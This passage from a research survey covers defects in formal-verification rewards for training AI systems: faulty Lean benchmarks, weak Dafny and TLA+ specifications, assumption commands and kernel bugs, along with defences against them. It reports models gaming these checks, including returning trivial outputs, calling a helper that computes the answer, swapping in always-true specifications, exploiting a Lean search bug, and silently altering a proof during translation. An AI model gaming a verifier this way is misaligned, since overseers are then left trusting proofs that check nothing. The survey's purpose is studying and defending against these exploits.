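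Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that flag risky patterns, many of which come from Lean's convention of giving every operation a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Across 13 released versions with 10,318 problems, the programs raised 4,833 findings. These are the main types:

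| Type of finding | Example | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 2/0 equals 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 2 − 3 equals 0 | 796 |
| Function outside its usual domain | √(−1) equals 0 | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers | 1/2 equals 0 | 538 |
| Fact assumed without proof | the file declares it as an axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample | specific values disprove the statement | 79 |

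Most findings are warnings. For 398 of the findings, the programs produced a machine-checked certificate that the statement was defective, and 208 of those were in the ProverBench benchmark. The total counts several copies of the same benchmark separately, so neither number is an error rate.

Defects in formal statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that two provers had never solved. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates. An AI system called Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124, from a famous list of open questions, that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the easy proof appeared.

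In training, a mistranslated statement often just becomes a different problem, as it did for AlphaProof, but a vacuous statement, whose assumptions contradict each other, can do harm. If one attempt in a GRPO group finds the contradiction and the others fail, the model learns to search for faulty assumptions.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument it came from was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked the model to translate it into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. The model used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result.

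Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. In one step, the written proof controls a quantity with four extra derivatives, while the Lean proof uses five. Lean confirms the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code does not check it line by line. A self-training loop that kept written solutions whenever a model could turn them into Lean would have the same weakness as answer matching, because Lean's guarantee covers only the Lean proof.

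### Weak specifications for programs

Few existing programs come with formal specifications, so developers often have models write them. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming exercises that an earlier project had translated into Dafny. The average reward on unseen exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581. This reward included a small credit for programs that compiled but failed verification.

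Some of that gain came from weak specifications. An exercise about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another exercise included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program was correct, but the model learned nothing about finding the solution. Tan looked closely at only five exercises, so nobody knows how much of the gain was real.

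Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, hard enough and free of obvious giveaways. On these, the reward peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, so the lower reward doesn't measure the cheating either. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a similar problem in a synthetic Verus dataset, where many tasks had conditions that any program would satisfy. Filtering left 67 good tasks.

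A verifier's acceptance rate can be almost meaningless if nobody checks the specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny for later translation into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs return the right result. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification, and another 3.4% stated a condition directly, which can be just as good.

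Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program that isn't linked to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs for a Rust version of MBPP and 14.8% for a set of LeetCode problems failed hidden tests. In Zhang's leaky MBPP runs, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. The models, languages and tests all differ, but the sound verifier with model-written specifications was not clearly better here than a weak test suite at keeping out wrong programs.

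TLA+, a language for describing systems such as databases, makes the shortcut especially easy. An engineer describes how the system moves from one state to the next and writes an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state. A program called TLC then checks the invariant in every reachable state. If a model writes both the description and the invariant, it can choose an invariant that is always true, and TLC will accept it whatever the problem.

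In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) screen out always-true invariants by making a small change to each invariant and running TLC again. If a counter runs from 0 to 2, the invariant "n is between 0 and 2" fails once the range becomes 1 to 2, because TLC finds the state where n is 0. No small change makes "true" fail, so it earns no credit. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model with this test in the reward, and it solved 9 of 30 unseen problems. Only one always-true invariant turned up across all their trained versions, but they also used the test to filter their training data, so the result doesn't show what a model would do without it. The test can also accept weak invariants. For example, "n is between 0 and 100" would pass, although it is far too loose for a counter that stops at 2.

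### Commands that assume a fact

Other proof languages have commands like Lean's `sorry` that let an author assume a fact without proving it. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) notes that programmers need them for facts about hardware and outside libraries, which lie beyond the verified code. But a model can also use one to assume what it should prove, and the verifier then reports no errors.

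Their system compares every submitted file with the original task and rejects any change to the code or the specification. It also rejects any assumption command that was not in the original. Both checks are necessary because a model can weaken the problem or fake the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models tried to replace a specification with one that is always true, and it also blocks such edits.

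The task itself may already contain the assumption. If a benchmark file declares its own theorem as an axiom, as ProverBench did in many places, a prover can cite the axiom as a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean's `sorry` creates the same risk when benchmark authors use it to mark an unsolved problem, because later code can cite the statement as if it were proved. They recommend using the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which records a statement without letting later code cite it.

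### Faults in the proof software

Lean's kernel checks proofs, but other software reports the result to the user, and that software can be wrong. In some older versions of Lean, including 4.9.0, one search command could report success on a theorem that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

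Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often the fault mattered by listing the assumptions behind every proof that compiled. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, they had to discard these successes by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover:

| Attempts per problem | Plain sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
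| 128 | 8 | 19 |

All these proofs had passed a text search for `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the larger numbers to tree search. For comparison, another prover solved 18 of the 659 problems with 32 sampled attempts each. Such a fault can earn a reward on many problems, as the word "python" could in the arithmetic experiments.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) described one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if hostile code was running alongside it. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

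Six days later, notes from Lean (2026) described a second bug, which comparator did not stop. The bug had already produced a false result, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (a famous open problem about whole numbers) that contained no `sorry`, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving a report.

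Separately written kernels offer some protection. June slides from Lean (2026) list several and note that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. One of the listed kernels, nanoda, did not have the second July bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

### What each defence catches

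These defences cover different openings, so a training loop needs several of them:

| Defence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the assumptions behind each proof | Unfinished proofs, added axioms, the Lean 4.9.0 fault | Kernel bugs, wrong statements |
| Recheck with a second kernel | Bugs that the two kernels do not share | Wrong statements |
| Forbid changes to the task | Weakened specifications | Specifications that were weak from the start |
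| Try an empty proof or look for contradictory assumptions | Trivial and vacuous statements | Wrong statements that are hard to prove |
| Test the specification on wrong outputs | Specifications that accept those outputs | Gaps that no chosen output exposes |

The first three are mechanical. Testing specifications takes more judgement, because someone has to supply the wrong outputs. In the sorting example, the first specification wrongly accepts [ ], the second [1, 1, 1] and the third [1, 1, 2]. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it for writing specifications that reject such outputs.

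This brings back the problem of incomplete tests, but the tests only have to expose gaps in one specification, once. Every later program must then meet that specification on all inputs. *VerusEval* (2026) avoids examples by using Verus to prove whether a new specification is equivalent to, stronger than or weaker than a trusted one. This requires a trusted specification, which new problems usually lack.

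### What people and models can formalise now

A loop with a proof checker can train only on problems that someone has stated formally. In mathematics, this has become much cheaper. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, turned 479 pages of analysis textbooks into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents to formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in one week, and estimate that this cost no more than a team of human experts would have. *Paper2Lean* (2026) formalised research papers, producing 110,910 lines after manual correction. Coverage remains uneven, and *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) notes that Lean's main mathematical library has little on numerical analysis.

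Line counts don't show whether the translations are right. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models both judged it faithful. This rule matched the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 cases. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, 87.2% of the statements compiled, but only 57.7% were accepted. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. In one rejected case, the agent had to state that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the agent's statement was false because the set containing only the zero matrix met its conditions but didn't contain the identity.

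Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from unfaithful statements. Compilation alone is therefore an unreliable check on translations.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote without tools, compared with 21% of its own. When stronger models reviewed the 54 rejected translations that compiled, they found only four real errors. The true success rate may be above 83%, but nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen these public textbooks in training. If a filter relied on GPT-5.2 as the judge, most of the translations it discarded would now be good.

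For software, finding proofs is no longer always the hard part. Strelbytska and colleagues translated TLA+ descriptions of systems into Verus and obtained 3,094 machine-checked proofs. The median cost per proof was $1.67 in a comparison of 492 of them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved all 40 tasks in their test set. But their rule-based translator could not handle 10,389 of the 16,459 problems. An AI translator handled far more, but about 9% of the problems it judged provable were trivial or vacuous, compared with 2% of the rule-based translations.

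Models still rarely succeed when they have to write the specification, the program and the proof. Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in 7.79% of attempts on 687 LeetCode problems in Rust, while leading models pass the tests on 60 to 90% of similar problems. Real projects also need longer specifications. Ma and colleagues' specifications for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 for a standard set of Dafny programs. Tan notes that formal verification today protects a narrow set of components, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

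Even verified software usually runs alongside code that no theorem covers. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an automated search for bugs in a compression library verified in Lean. The search found a memory error in Lean's own runtime and a way to crash the library's archive reader, which had no specification.
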